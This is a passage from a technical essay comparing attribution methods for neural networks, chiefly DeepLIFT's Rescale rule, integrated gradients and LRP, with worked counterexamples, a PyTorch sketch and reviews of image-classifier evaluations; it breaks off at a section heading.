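The preprint also uses the trick at the network's input, for DNA. Say a filter's weights for A, C, G and T at one position are 5, 5, 5 and 7. Exactly one letter is always present, so subtracting the mean of 5.5 from all four weights and adding 5.5 to the bias leaves the filter's output unchanged but changes the scores. With an all-zeros reference, an A at that position contributes 5 to the filter before the subtraction and −0.5 after it. The negative score makes more sense, because A is one of the three letters to which the filter responds less. After the subtraction, the all-zeros input also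 produces the filter's average response over the four letters, which makes it a much less peculiar reference for DNA.

Software packages differ in how much of this they handle. By default, innsight ignores the last activation, so the scores refer to the logits. Captum computes scores for whatever output the model returns, and its softmax rule doesn't subtract the mean. Captum users whose model ends in a softmax therefore have to remove the softmax first and subtract the mean separately.

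Some networks have no single natural target. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial from the genomics software library tangermeme, uses a model that predicts a profile with one number for each of 1,000 positions along a stretch of DNA. To get a single number to explain, the tutorial multiplies each position's logit by its softmax probability and adds up the products, so that the positions with the strongest predicted signal count most. The probabilities depend on the input too, so unless an implementation holds them fixed, the backward pass through this target also needs a rule for products.

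## Two equivalent networks that receive different scores

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can assign different scores to two networks that compute the same function. They call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input, even if their layers and weights differ. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give such networks identical scores. They argue that attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs, a definition that doesn't involve hidden units.

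They also worry that, in practice, scores could vary for reasons unrelated to the prediction. A network often has more parameters than its task needs, so several settings of the weights can produce the same function. The random initialisation may decide which setting training reaches, and the scores could depend on that setting. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) restates this worry by saying that scores may leak information about the architecture. It counts SHAP among the methods that satisfy the axiom and DeepLIFT among those that don't.

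### The counterexample

The two networks differ only in where they subtract 1:

$$A(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

$$B(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

If $x_1 \ge 1$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ both equal $x_1 - 1$, so the networks give the same output. If $x_1 < 1$, the outer ReLU receives a negative number in A and zero or a negative number in B, so both networks output 0.

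At the input (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1. The Rescale multipliers are as follows.

| Network | ReLU | Its input, reference → actual | Its output, reference → actual | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | on $x_1$ | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 1 |
| A | on $x_2$ | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
| A | outer | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 | ½ |
| B | on $x_1 - 1$ | −1 → 2 | 0 → 2 | ⅔ |
| B | on $x_2$ | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |
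| B | outer | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 1 |

In network A, $x_1$ scores $3 \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac12 = 1.5$ and $x_2$ scores $1 \cdot 1 \cdot (-1) \cdot \tfrac12 = -0.5$. In network B, $x_1$ scores $3 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot 1 = 2$ and $x_2$ scores $1 \cdot 1 \cdot (-1) \cdot 1 = -1$. Both pairs add up to 1, so both satisfy completeness. The scores differ because the networks subtract 1 at different points. Network A subtracts it after combining the two inputs, so Rescale halves both contributions. Network B subtracts it from $x_1$ alone, so Rescale takes the full 1 off $x_1$'s contribution and leaves $x_2$'s unchanged.

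Integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. On the straight path the input is $(3\alpha, \alpha)$, and the output stays at 0 until $\alpha = \tfrac12$. After that the gradient is $(1, -1)$, so its average over the whole path is $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. Multiplying by the input changes, 3 and 1, gives the scores. The calculation uses only gradients of the function, which are the same in A and B.

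Gradient×input is also invariant, giving scores of 3 and −1 for both networks, but these scores sum to 2 while the output is 1. Implementation invariance alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer a method.

RevealCancel happens to pass this test. The outer ReLU receives pushes of +3 and −1 in network A, starting from −1, and pushes of +2 and −1 in network B, starting from 0. In both cases the rule's averaging formula gives 1.5 to the positive push and −0.5 to the negative one. But it fails on a rewritten version of the saturation network. For non-negative inputs,

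$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1) - i_2\big).$$

At (3, 1), Rescale gave scores of 0.75 and 0.25 for the form on the left. In the form on the right, the inner ReLU's input goes from 1 to −2 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ⅓. The outer ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is ½. The score is therefore $3 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.5$ for $i_1$ and $1 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.5$ for $i_2$. RevealCancel also gives the two forms different scores, because it reduces to Rescale when, as here, all the inputs that reach a ReLU shift its input in the same direction.

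### Why average slopes don't multiply

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule. Ordinary slopes multiply along a path, and the product is the slope of the whole, whichever hidden quantities lie in between. DeepLIFT multiplies ratios of finite differences instead, and they write that in general

$$\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta u} \neq \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta h} \cdot \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta u},$$

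where $u$ is the input, $h$ a hidden quantity and $y$ the output. If all three are single numbers, though, $\Delta h$ cancels and the two sides are equal. A network with only one input feature can't show the problem at all, because completeness already fixes that feature's score. The trouble starts when a unit combines several inputs that don't move in step.

Network B has such a unit. On the straight path, the ReLU on $x_1 - 1$ is active for $\alpha > \tfrac13$ and the outer ReLU for $\alpha > \tfrac12$. The output responds to $x_1$ only while both are active, which is half the path, so the true average slope is ½. Rescale averages each ReLU's slope separately and multiplies the averages, which gives $\tfrac23 \cdot 1 = \tfrac23$.

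The factor of 1 for the outer ReLU comes from comparing its endpoints, 0 and 1. In between, its input first falls to −⅓, because $x_2$ starts to affect it before $x_1$ does. Using the fraction of the path on which each ReLU is active would not repair the rule. The product would be $\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$, which is also wrong, because the outer ReLU is active only when the inner one is, so the fractions can't simply be multiplied. The scores would be 1 and −0.5, and completeness would fail, whereas it holds with Rescale's endpoint ratios.

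In network A, the outer ReLU's input moves from −1 to 1 at a constant rate and the inner ReLUs stay active throughout, so Rescale and integrated gradients agree.

### Rescale as a modified gradient

Although the chain rule fails for ratios as a statement about the function, Rescale still uses it as a recipe for computation. Ancona and colleagues used this to put several methods into one formula. They keep backpropagation's sum over paths but replace the slope $f'(z)$ at each nonlinearity with some other function $s(z)$:

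$$\frac{\partial^{s} S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p \in P_i} \Big( \prod_{w \in p} w \prod_{z \in p} s(z) \Big),$$

where $P_i$ is the set of paths from feature $i$ to output $c$. The choice of $s$ determines the method.

| Method | $s(z)$ | The result times |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | $f'(z)$ | $x_i$ |
| LRP, with a negligible $\epsilon$ | $f(z)/z$ | $x_i$ |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | $\big(f(z) - f(\bar z)\big)/(z - \bar z)$ | $x_i - \bar x_i$ |

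The Rescale entry restates DeepLIFT's backward pass. Integrated gradients doesn't fit the formula because it does not change the slopes and instead averages the full gradient over many inputs.

In any library with automatic differentiation, a programmer can therefore do what Captum does and replace only the derivative of the nonlinearity. Ancona and colleagues print a five-line TensorFlow version for LRP, which needs only a nonlinearity's own input and output. Rescale also needs its input from the reference run. In PyTorch, the same idea applied to network A looks like this:

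```python
import torch

class RescaleReLU(torch.autograd.Function):
    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, z, z_ref):
        ctx.save_for_backward(z, z_ref)
        return z.clamp(min=0)

    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, grad):
        z, z_ref = ctx.saved_tensors
        dz = z - z_ref
        dy = z.clamp(min=0) - z_ref.clamp(min=0)
        s = torch.where(dz.abs() < 1e-10, (z > 0).float(), dy / dz)
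        return grad * s, None

relu = RescaleReLU.apply
x = torch.tensor([3., 1.], requires_grad=True)
r = torch.zeros(2)                                 # the reference

a, a_ref = relu(x, r), r.clamp(min=0)              # inner ReLUs
h, h_ref = a[0] - 1 - a[1], a_ref[0] - 1 - a_ref[1]
relu(h, h_ref).backward()                          # outer ReLU
print((x - r).detach() * x.grad)                   # 1.5, -0.5
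```

The forward pass is unchanged, so the network makes the same predictions. Moving the subtraction of 1 to the line for the inner ReLUs turns the program into network B and changes the scores to 2 and −1.

The formula applies to dense, convolutional and recurrent layers, as long as no unit multiplies two activations. For pooling, Ancona and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient, as the public DeepLIFT code did in September 2017.

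For ReLU networks, whether LRP satisfies implementation invariance depends on how it treats the bias. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP, like DeepLIFT, breaks the axiom on networks A and B. The table supports this only for the version of LRP that leaves the bias out of its denominators, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 for network A and 2 and −1 for network B. When the denominators include the bias, LRP reduces to gradient×input and gives 3 and −1 for both networks.

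### When the methods coincide

A linear model, $S(x) = \sum_i a_i x_i + b$, has no slopes to replace, so every choice of $s$ yields the coefficient $a_i$. The gradient is also the same everywhere on the path. With a zero reference, integrated gradients and all the methods in the table therefore give feature $i$ the score $a_i x_i$. Occlusion does too, since setting $x_i$ to 0 removes exactly that term.

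A ReLU network behaves like a linear model between the reference and the input if every ReLU is either active at both points or inactive at both. The Rescale ratio for each ReLU then equals its slope, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. The inputs that produce a given pattern of active and inactive ReLUs form a convex region, because each layer adds only linear inequalities. The straight path from the reference to the input therefore stays inside the region, and the gradient is constant along it. As a result, Rescale and integrated gradients both equal the gradient times the difference from the reference. Sarpong and Commey list a special case of this, the convergence of Rescale to integrated gradients for small input increments. That case has little bearing on the usual situation, in which a black image or a shuffled sequence is far from the input and many units switch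 in between.

Bias-free ReLU networks with an all-zeros reference are a more interesting case, because there the methods coincide at any distance. Without biases, the all-zeros input makes every hidden activation zero, so the Rescale ratio is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 0}{z - 0} = \begin{cases} 1 & z > 0 \\ 0 & z < 0, \end{cases}$$

which is both the ReLU's slope and LRP's $f(z)/z$. Rescale, LRP and gradient×input are therefore identical. Integrated gradients joins them for a different reason. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every hidden unit's input by $\alpha$, so no ReLU changes state anywhere on the path from $0$ to $x$. The gradient at $\alpha x$ is then the gradient at $x$, and so is the average.

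Within this class, Rescale satisfies implementation invariance because gradient×input does. Counterexamples such as A and B need a bias; without the −1, the two networks are identical.

For other nonlinearities, the methods agree only partially. In a bias-free network with a zero reference, LRP and Rescale still coincide if $f(0) = 0$, as with tanh, but gradient×input differs. At $z = 2$, LRP and Rescale use the ratio $\tanh(2)/2$, about 0.48, while gradient×input uses the slope, about 0.07. With a sigmoid, $f(0)$ is 0.5, so LRP and Rescale also differ. At $z = 0.01$, LRP's factor is about $0.5025/0.01 = 50$, against 0.25 for Rescale with a zero reference. Ancona and colleagues saw this effect in their heatmaps for sigmoid networks, where LRP concentrated its scores on a few pixels.

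### Integrated gradients layer by layer

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, prove that Rescale and integrated gradients are the same within a single layer. Take a unit $y = f(z)$ with $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and treat the activations $x_i$ of the layer below as its inputs. As in the minimum network, $z$ changes at a constant rate along the straight path, so the integrated gradient for $x_i$ is

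$$\Delta x_i \int_0^1 w_i\, f'(\bar z + \alpha\, \Delta z)\, d\alpha = w_i\, \Delta x_i\, \frac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{\Delta z},$$

by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The right-hand side is the Rescale contribution. Deng and colleagues conclude that one can regard DeepLIFT with Rescale as a layer-wise version of integrated gradients.

They use this to compare how methods divide interactions between features. For a term like $x_1^2 x_2$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divides the credit in proportion to the powers, giving ⅔ to $x_1$ and ⅓ to $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives each ½. Within a layer, Rescale divides credit the same way as integrated gradients. ReLUs have no useful Taylor expansion, so the comparison is meant for networks with softplus, a smooth approximation to the ReLU. The equation above holds without this substitution.

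The theorem doesn't make Rescale equal to integrated gradients for a whole network, as the example of network B showed. The two methods differ because Rescale uses a separate straight path for each layer. When the input of network B moves straight from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the outputs of the two inner ReLUs move from (0, 0) to (0, ⅓) and then to (2, 1). Rescale treats them as moving straight from (0, 0) to (2, 1).

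In this small network, Rescale's assumption corresponds to an input path. First $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ stays at 0, and then both move in a straight line to (3, 1). The output doesn't change on the first stretch. On the second, the gradient is $(1, -1)$ throughout, so integrating it gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of −1, the same scores as Rescale. Both pairs of Rescale scores are therefore path integrals of the same function, along different paths determined by each network's wiring.

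In larger networks there may be no such path. Suppose a layer contains both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the layer's activations go from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and the straight line between them passes through (1, ½). No value of $x$ produces that point, since the first activation is 1 only when $x = 1$, and the second is then 0. Rescale never runs the network at that point, but it gives the same scores as integrated gradients would along a path through it.

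### The case for function-level axioms

Nothing obliges a user to accept implementation invariance, so the argument has to be about what goes wrong without it. Subtracting network B from network A gives a single network with output 0 for every input. At (3, 1), the Rescale scores subtract too:

$$x_1: 1.5 - 2 = -0.5, \qquad x_2: -0.5 - (-1) = 0.5.$$

Rescale thus gives $x_1$ a negative score and $x_2$ a positive one, although neither affects the network's output. The two scores correctly sum to 0. Integrated gradients gives both features a score of 0. Sundararajan and colleagues have a separate axiom, Sensitivity(b), also called dummy, which requires a score of zero for any variable the function doesn't depend on. Rescale violates it for the same reason that it violates implementation invariance.

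The same problem can arise when an engineer replaces a group of operations with a faster equivalent. The heatmaps may change even though every prediction stays the same. For example, for the minimum of two inputs at (5, 3), Captum assigns 1.5 to each input if the network uses the built-in operation, but 0 and 3 if it computes the minimum with ReLUs.

Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Eric Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing, that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, completeness and linearity together. (Linearity means that the scores of a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their scores.) Path methods integrate the gradient along some path from the reference to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues then prove that the straight path, which integrated gradients uses, is the only single path that always treats symmetric features alike.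 *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) traces much of the method's theoretical appeal to these claims. However, "path method" here has to include averages over several paths, which satisfy the same axioms, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. The Shapley value is one such average, so although the axioms exclude Rescale, they don't single out integrated gradients.

### The case for using the network's actual units

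One defence of Rescale is that A and B are wired differently, and the wiring matters to someone who wants to prune a unit, repair a layer or find out where a network applies a threshold. A method that ignores the wiring can't help with these tasks. The scores of 2 and −1 reflect the fact that in network B, the first unit of $x_1$'s value never gets past its own ReLU. In network A it does get past, and the subtraction happens later, at the expense of both inputs.

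Function-level methods also depend on arbitrary choices about how the features are measured. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients splits the output of $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) equally between the two features. If the first feature is instead recorded as its square root $u$, the model computes $u^2 x_2$ and makes the same predictions, but integrated gradients gives ⅔ to the first feature and ⅓ to the second. Implementation invariance stops the scores from depending on how the function is implemented, but it allows this difference because it only concerns networks that take the same inputs.

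Rescale also has the advantage of using activations from only two runs, on the input and on the reference. If both are realistic, the network is never run on an unrealistic input. Almost every point on the straight path between two DNA sequences has positions that are, for example, part A and part G. Such sequences don't exist in nature and weren't in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about the Shapley value, which mixes pieces of the input with pieces of the reference, but it also applies to their own method.

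Sarpong and Commey treat such disputes as a choice of axioms, and say that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. That seems fair for A and B, where either pair of scores is defensible. It is harder to accept for A minus B, where any nonzero score misleads a reader who wants to know which inputs matter. A reader who wants to know about the wiring would be better served by the contributions of the hidden units, which DeepLIFT also computes. The objection therefore holds for input scores.

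The choice of implementation probably has little effect on Rescale scores in many trained networks. Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale and integrated gradients were highly correlated on most of the networks they tested, except where units multiply activations. Integrated gradients gives equivalent networks the same scores, so if the Rescale scores of two equivalent networks are both close to their integrated gradients scores, they must also be close to each other.

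### Stability under small changes

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose requirements weaker than implementation invariance. They want scores to change little when the input, the model or the data distribution changes little, and redundant features to receive consistent scores. They prove that DeepLIFT meets the three stability requirements as long as no unit crosses its activation boundary, but that it violates the redundancy requirement in general.

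Rescale multipliers can change while the pattern of active units stays fixed, although the stability proof assumes they are constant. In the threshold network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ with reference 0, the multiplier is $(x - 10)/x$, which rises from 0.167 at $x = 12$ to 0.231 at $x = 13$, while the ReLU stays active on the input and inactive on the reference. The proof's conclusion about small input changes still holds, because the multiplier varies continuously. It also holds at most boundaries between activation patterns, because the multiplier can jump only if a ReLU's input is zero on both the input and the reference, as in the minimum network.

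The redundancy result is less damaging to DeepLIFT than it sounds. The counterexample is a linear model, $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with unequal weights and two features that have the same value. DeepLIFT gives the features unequal scores, but so do integrated gradients and every other method that agrees with them on linear models. If the model weights one copy five times as heavily as the other, unequal scores also describe the model accurately. Sengupta and colleagues show that integrated gradients meets the requirement when the model treats the redundant features symmetrically, and DeepLIFT also meets it in a symmetric linear model.

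Their measurements are more directly relevant to retraining. They define drift as the average distance between the scores before and after a change, and compare successive checkpoints of the same model or copies trained from different seeds.

| Data | Model | Integrated gradients, drift | DeepLIFT, drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG recordings | Two-layer ReLU network | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Human activity sensors | Two-layer ReLU network | 0.32 | 0.78 |
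| Norwegian electricity load | LSTM, a recurrent network with gates | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Under added input noise and artificial redundancy, by contrast, the two methods differ by less than 0.003 on all three data sets. One would expect the extra drift on the two ReLU networks if DeepLIFT reacted to weight changes that hardly affect the function, but the drift doesn't prove this, because training also changes the function and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The numbers also need some caution, because the same table contains a drift of −0.29 for SHAP, although the definition allows no negative values. Low drift doesn't show that a method is faithful either, since, as Sengupta and colleagues point out, a method that returned the same scores for every input would have no drift.

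### Equal deletion scores, different stories

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) compares the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on neural networks that plan delivery routes. At each step the network chooses the next customer, subject to limits such as vehicle capacity, time windows and total distance. The study tests three designs for the encoder and two for the part that chooses the next customer. It uses 128 problems with 50 customers each and computes the attribution scores with Captum.

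In the deletion test, Afifi perturbs the highest-scoring customers and checks whether the network changes its decision. With gradient scores, perturbing the top customer changes the decision in 46 to 52 per cent of steps. Averaged over the six networks, the three methods differ by at most 2 percentage points in this rate, so they are about equally faithful by this measure.

However, the scores differ when grouped by type of constraint. For the attention-based encoder, the gradient assigns about 60 per cent of its total to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients assigns over 40 per cent to time windows, its largest share. For the two graph-based encoders, both methods score geometry highest. DeepLIFT assigns its largest share to a mixed group that includes the running state of the route, such as the vehicle's remaining capacity. A dispatcher who asked why the network chose a customer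 could therefore get a different answer from each method.

These results are compatible because the deletion test removes whole customers. Three methods can agree that customer 17 matters most but disagree about whether its location or its time window is the reason, and removing customer 17 doesn't show which is right. Some disagreement is also expected because the plain gradient measures sensitivity, while the other two methods measure contributions relative to a reference. In addition, the attention layers multiply activations together, so DeepLIFT's contributions are no longer guaranteed to add up to the output's difference from its reference value. Afifi treats the disagreement as a reason to report several criteria, not as a fault of any one method.

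The study also retrained each network from different random seeds, which is the situation behind the original worry about implementation. Two seeds gave the same top-scoring customer only about half the time. The rate was about the same for DeepLIFT as for the gradient and integrated gradients, which both satisfy implementation invariance. That axiom applies only to networks that compute the same function, and retrained networks generally compute somewhat different ones.

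## Tests on image classifiers: erased pixels, random subsets and randomised weights

Small hand-built networks show how Rescale can succeed or fail, but not how often it does each in a trained network. Three experiments between 2017 and 2020 tested DeepLIFT on image classifiers. The first erased the pixels with the highest scores, the second removed random groups of pixels, and the third replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

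### Turning one digit into another

Shrikumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and a softmax, and reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on the test set. Its convolutions moved in steps of more than one pixel, so it didn't need max pooling, and this avoided the open question of how to score a maximum. The reference was an all-black image, matching the digits' background.

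Suppose the image shows an 8, and the goal is to make the network read it as a 3 by erasing pixels. For each pixel $i$, one subtracts its score for the target class $t$ from its score for the original class $o$:

$$S_i^{\text{diff}} = S_{i,o} - S_{i,t}.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them, a fifth of the image. They then recorded how far the log-odds of the target against the original class had risen. With a softmax, these log-odds are simply the difference between two logits:

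$$\log \frac{p_t}{p_o} = y_t - y_o.$$

If a pixel contributes 4 to the logit for 8 and 1.5 to the logit for 3, its difference is 2.5. Erasing it in a linear network would raise the log-odds of 3 over 8 by exactly 2.5. The gain in a nonlinear network also depends on which other pixels have been erased, so a good ranking has to favour pixels that have a large effect when erased together.

The comparison used 1,000 test images of the original digit. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel produced larger gains than the other backpropagation methods. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative signals and so has trouble separating evidence for one class from evidence for another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient×input. Using 10 steps instead of 5 to compute its integral made little difference, so a coarse approximation probably didn't limit its performance. The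 paper's example image is one on which gradient×input and integrated gradients did especially well, so it doesn't favour DeepLIFT.

Results on this task got worse when Shrikumar and colleagues replaced RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers. It doesn't follow that Rescale did worse than integrated gradients or gradient×input.

The DeepLIFT paper interprets the near-tie between integrated gradients and gradient×input as a sign that saturation and threshold failures are uncommon on MNIST. Gradient×input, integrated gradients and Rescale coincide in a bias-free ReLU network with a black reference, so they should nearly tie wherever the biases are small compared with the weighted inputs. If the biases were small in this test, Rescale had little chance to improve on gradient×input, because its advantage is in handling those two failures.

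One possible reason RevealCancel does better is that the other three methods can miss a stroke that has completely switched off a unit supporting the target class. The ReLU inside the minimum network shows how this could happen. Let $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$ be a unit that supports the class 3, where $i_1$ measures a stroke that both digits share and $i_2$ a stroke that only the 8 has. At $(3, 5)$ the unit outputs 0, and gradient×input, integrated gradients and Rescale all give $i_2$ a score of 0 through it, even though erasing the extra stroke would raise the output to 3. RevealCancel gives $i_2$ a score of −1.5 for the class 3, which adds 1.5 to its score difference and moves it up the list of pixels to erase. The experiment didn't isolate this mechanism, so it remains a conjecture.

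The objection that deletion produces unfamiliar images mostly doesn't apply to this test, because erased pixels turn black, like the background, and an 8 with a stroke missing can still look like a digit. But the test only covers changes that erase part of a digit. A black pixel doesn't differ from the reference and always scores zero, so the scores can't show where to add a stroke to turn a 3 into an 8.

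It also depends only on the order of the scores and on which ones are positive, so doubling all the scores wouldn't change which pixels are erased. The same is true of other tests that remove pixels in order of score, such as the pixel flipping on the VMamba classifier described later. These tests can show that a method finds influential pixels, but not that a pixel with a score of 2 matters twice as much as one with a score of 1.

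### Predicting the effect of random removals

Ancona and colleagues devised a test that uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. They introduced it with a handwritten zero and a network that uses sigmoids. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. A person might prefer the integrated gradients map, because an empty middle is good evidence for a zero. To check, they removed pixels one at a time in the order each method gave. Removing the first pixels in occlusion's order changed the output more, but after about 20 removals the integrated gradients order had produced the larger total change.

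Occlusion scores each pixel with all the others in place. If many pixels in the middle support the same conclusion, removing one of them does little and removing them together does a lot. Ancona and colleagues turned this into a property that they call Sensitivity-$n$. A method satisfies it if, for every set $A$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output when all of those features are removed:

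$$\sum_{i \in A} R_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{[x_A = 0]}).$$

With $n = 1$ this is the definition of occlusion. When $n$ is the total number of features, it is completeness with an all-zeros reference.

When features interact, a method generally can't satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$. In the saturation network at (1, 1), Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0, but Sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1. Rescale's scores of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy only Sensitivity-2, and occlusion's scores of 0 and 0 satisfy only Sensitivity-1.

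Ancona and colleagues prove that all the methods they compare satisfy the property for every $n$ only if the model is linear. Some of the methods, though, fail because features interact, not because the model is curved. In the model $x_1^2 + x_2$, with a reference of zero, occlusion, integrated gradients and Rescale all give the scores $x_1^2$ and $x_2$, which exactly match the change in output when either or both features are removed. Gradient×input fails because it gives the first feature a score of $2x_1^2$.

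Since real networks have interactions, the experiment measures how closely each method's summed scores match the change in output when pixels are erased. For a given image and a given $n$, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of $n$ pixels, because there are too many sets to test them all (an MNIST image has about $2 \times 10^{22}$ sets of ten). They calculated the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the changes in output, and averaged it over about 1,000 images. They repeated this for values of $n$ from 1 to about 80 per cent of the features.

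For MNIST they trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network with each of four nonlinearities (ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus). Accuracies ranged from 97.9 to 99.1 per cent. They also trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, and it reached 80.5 per cent. The largest model was Inception V3, a much deeper network for ImageNet photographs. It correctly classified 95.9 per cent of the 1,000 images they tested. They tested DeepLIFT only with the Rescale rule.

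The high correlation between Rescale and integrated gradients noted earlier comes from this experiment and was strongest in the simpler networks. It is little evidence that either method is right. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the output, and the errors appeared in the heatmaps as fine-grained noise. Rescale could therefore closely match integrated gradients on such a network and still give many pixels the wrong sign.

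Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important features, as expected, because it satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. Its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew, though in simple models it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for the combined effects of many features. Gradient×input was sometimes closer to occlusion than the other gradient-based methods were, for instance in the fully connected MNIST network with tanh.

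On a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, all the methods performed equally well, with the highest possible correlation at almost every $n$. Ancona and colleagues infer that the network behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing regardless of the others. Attribution methods may therefore agree on a network because the network is simple.

Two features of the design affect what the correlations mean. The first is that removing a pixel turns it mid-grey, because Ancona and colleagues set removed features to 0 after scaling the images so that black was −1 and white was 1. The all-zeros baseline is therefore a uniformly grey image, and removing a background pixel from an MNIST image adds a grey dot. This also helps to explain why integrated gradients could give high scores to the empty middle of the zero, where the pixels differ from the baseline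 by −1. The same pixels would have scored zero in the digit-conversion test, which used black as the reference.

The second is that the Pearson correlation ignores scale. A method whose scores were all twice as large as they should be would have a correlation of 1, although it would violate completeness. The measure can therefore fail to detect inflation like that of gradient×input in the threshold network, if the inflation is the same for every feature. A high correlation at a given $n$ means that a method tends to give larger sums to the sets of that size that matter more, but the sums themselves may be inaccurate.

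### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers changes its outputs, so an explanation of those outputs should change too. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check in 2018 and found that guided backpropagation failed it. In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf applied it to many more methods that modify the backward pass, including several versions of LRP and DeepLIFT.

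They used the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 validation images, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They randomised the weights progressively from the last layer to the first and compared each new heatmap with the original using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. In a second test, they kept the original weights and compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class.

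For some methods, the similarity stayed close to 1 in both tests, even after several layers had random weights. For the others, the heatmaps for the correct class and the random class had similarities between about 0.4 and 0.8. Among the methods with modified backward passes, only DeepLIFT passed. LRP's basic rule also passed, but Sixt and colleagues count it as a gradient method because it reduces to gradient×input in a ReLU network.

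In one example, they used the version of LRP that keeps only positive contributions to explain a VGG-16 prediction, making one heatmap for the class "Persian cat" and another for "King Charles spaniel". After both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the total difference between them was 0.000371. The maps were practically the same, so someone who saw only the cat heatmap might find it convincing without knowing that the method would produce nearly the same picture to explain a dog.

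#### How a chain of positive shares loses the class

The positive-only rule, called the $z^+$-rule, divides each unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions and leaves out the negative ones. The shares for one layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together.

Take a layer with two units above and two below, all with activation 1. The first upper unit has weights 1 and 1, the second has weights 1 and −1. (Biases of −1 and 1 keep both upper activations at 1.) Under the $z^+$-rule, the first upper unit divides its relevance equally and the second gives everything to the first lower unit:

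$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now stack several copies of this layer and start with relevance 1 on one of two classes.

| Layers | Starting from class 1 | Starting from class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| 4 | (0.688, 0.313) | (0.625, 0.375) |
| 8 | (0.668, 0.332) | (0.664, 0.336) |

Each layer halves the gap between the two columns. By the eighth layer the starting class hardly affects the scores.

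Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Every column of a product $A_1 A_2$ is a combination of the columns of $A_1$, with entries of $A_2$ as coefficients. If no entry is negative, the new columns lie inside the cone that the old ones span. The cone narrows with each further matrix until all the columns point in the same direction. The product then has rank 1, so it turns any starting vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of roughly VGG-16's layer sizes, the columns became indistinguishable to the computer's precision after seven multiplications.

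The last layer determines which class is being explained, so its influence is the first to disappear. Only the fixed direction set by the early layers remains, and in an image network these layers respond to low-level features such as edges.

To follow the loss through real networks, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass with pairs of random vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the results at each layer. A value of 1 means that both vectors point in the same direction. Across 1,000 such paths per network, every method reached a similarity of at least 0.99 except DeepLIFT, basic LRP and one setting of LRP that gave negative contributions a large weight. That LRP setting converged less on VGG-16, but its heatmaps were noisy.

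#### Why DeepLIFT keeps the class

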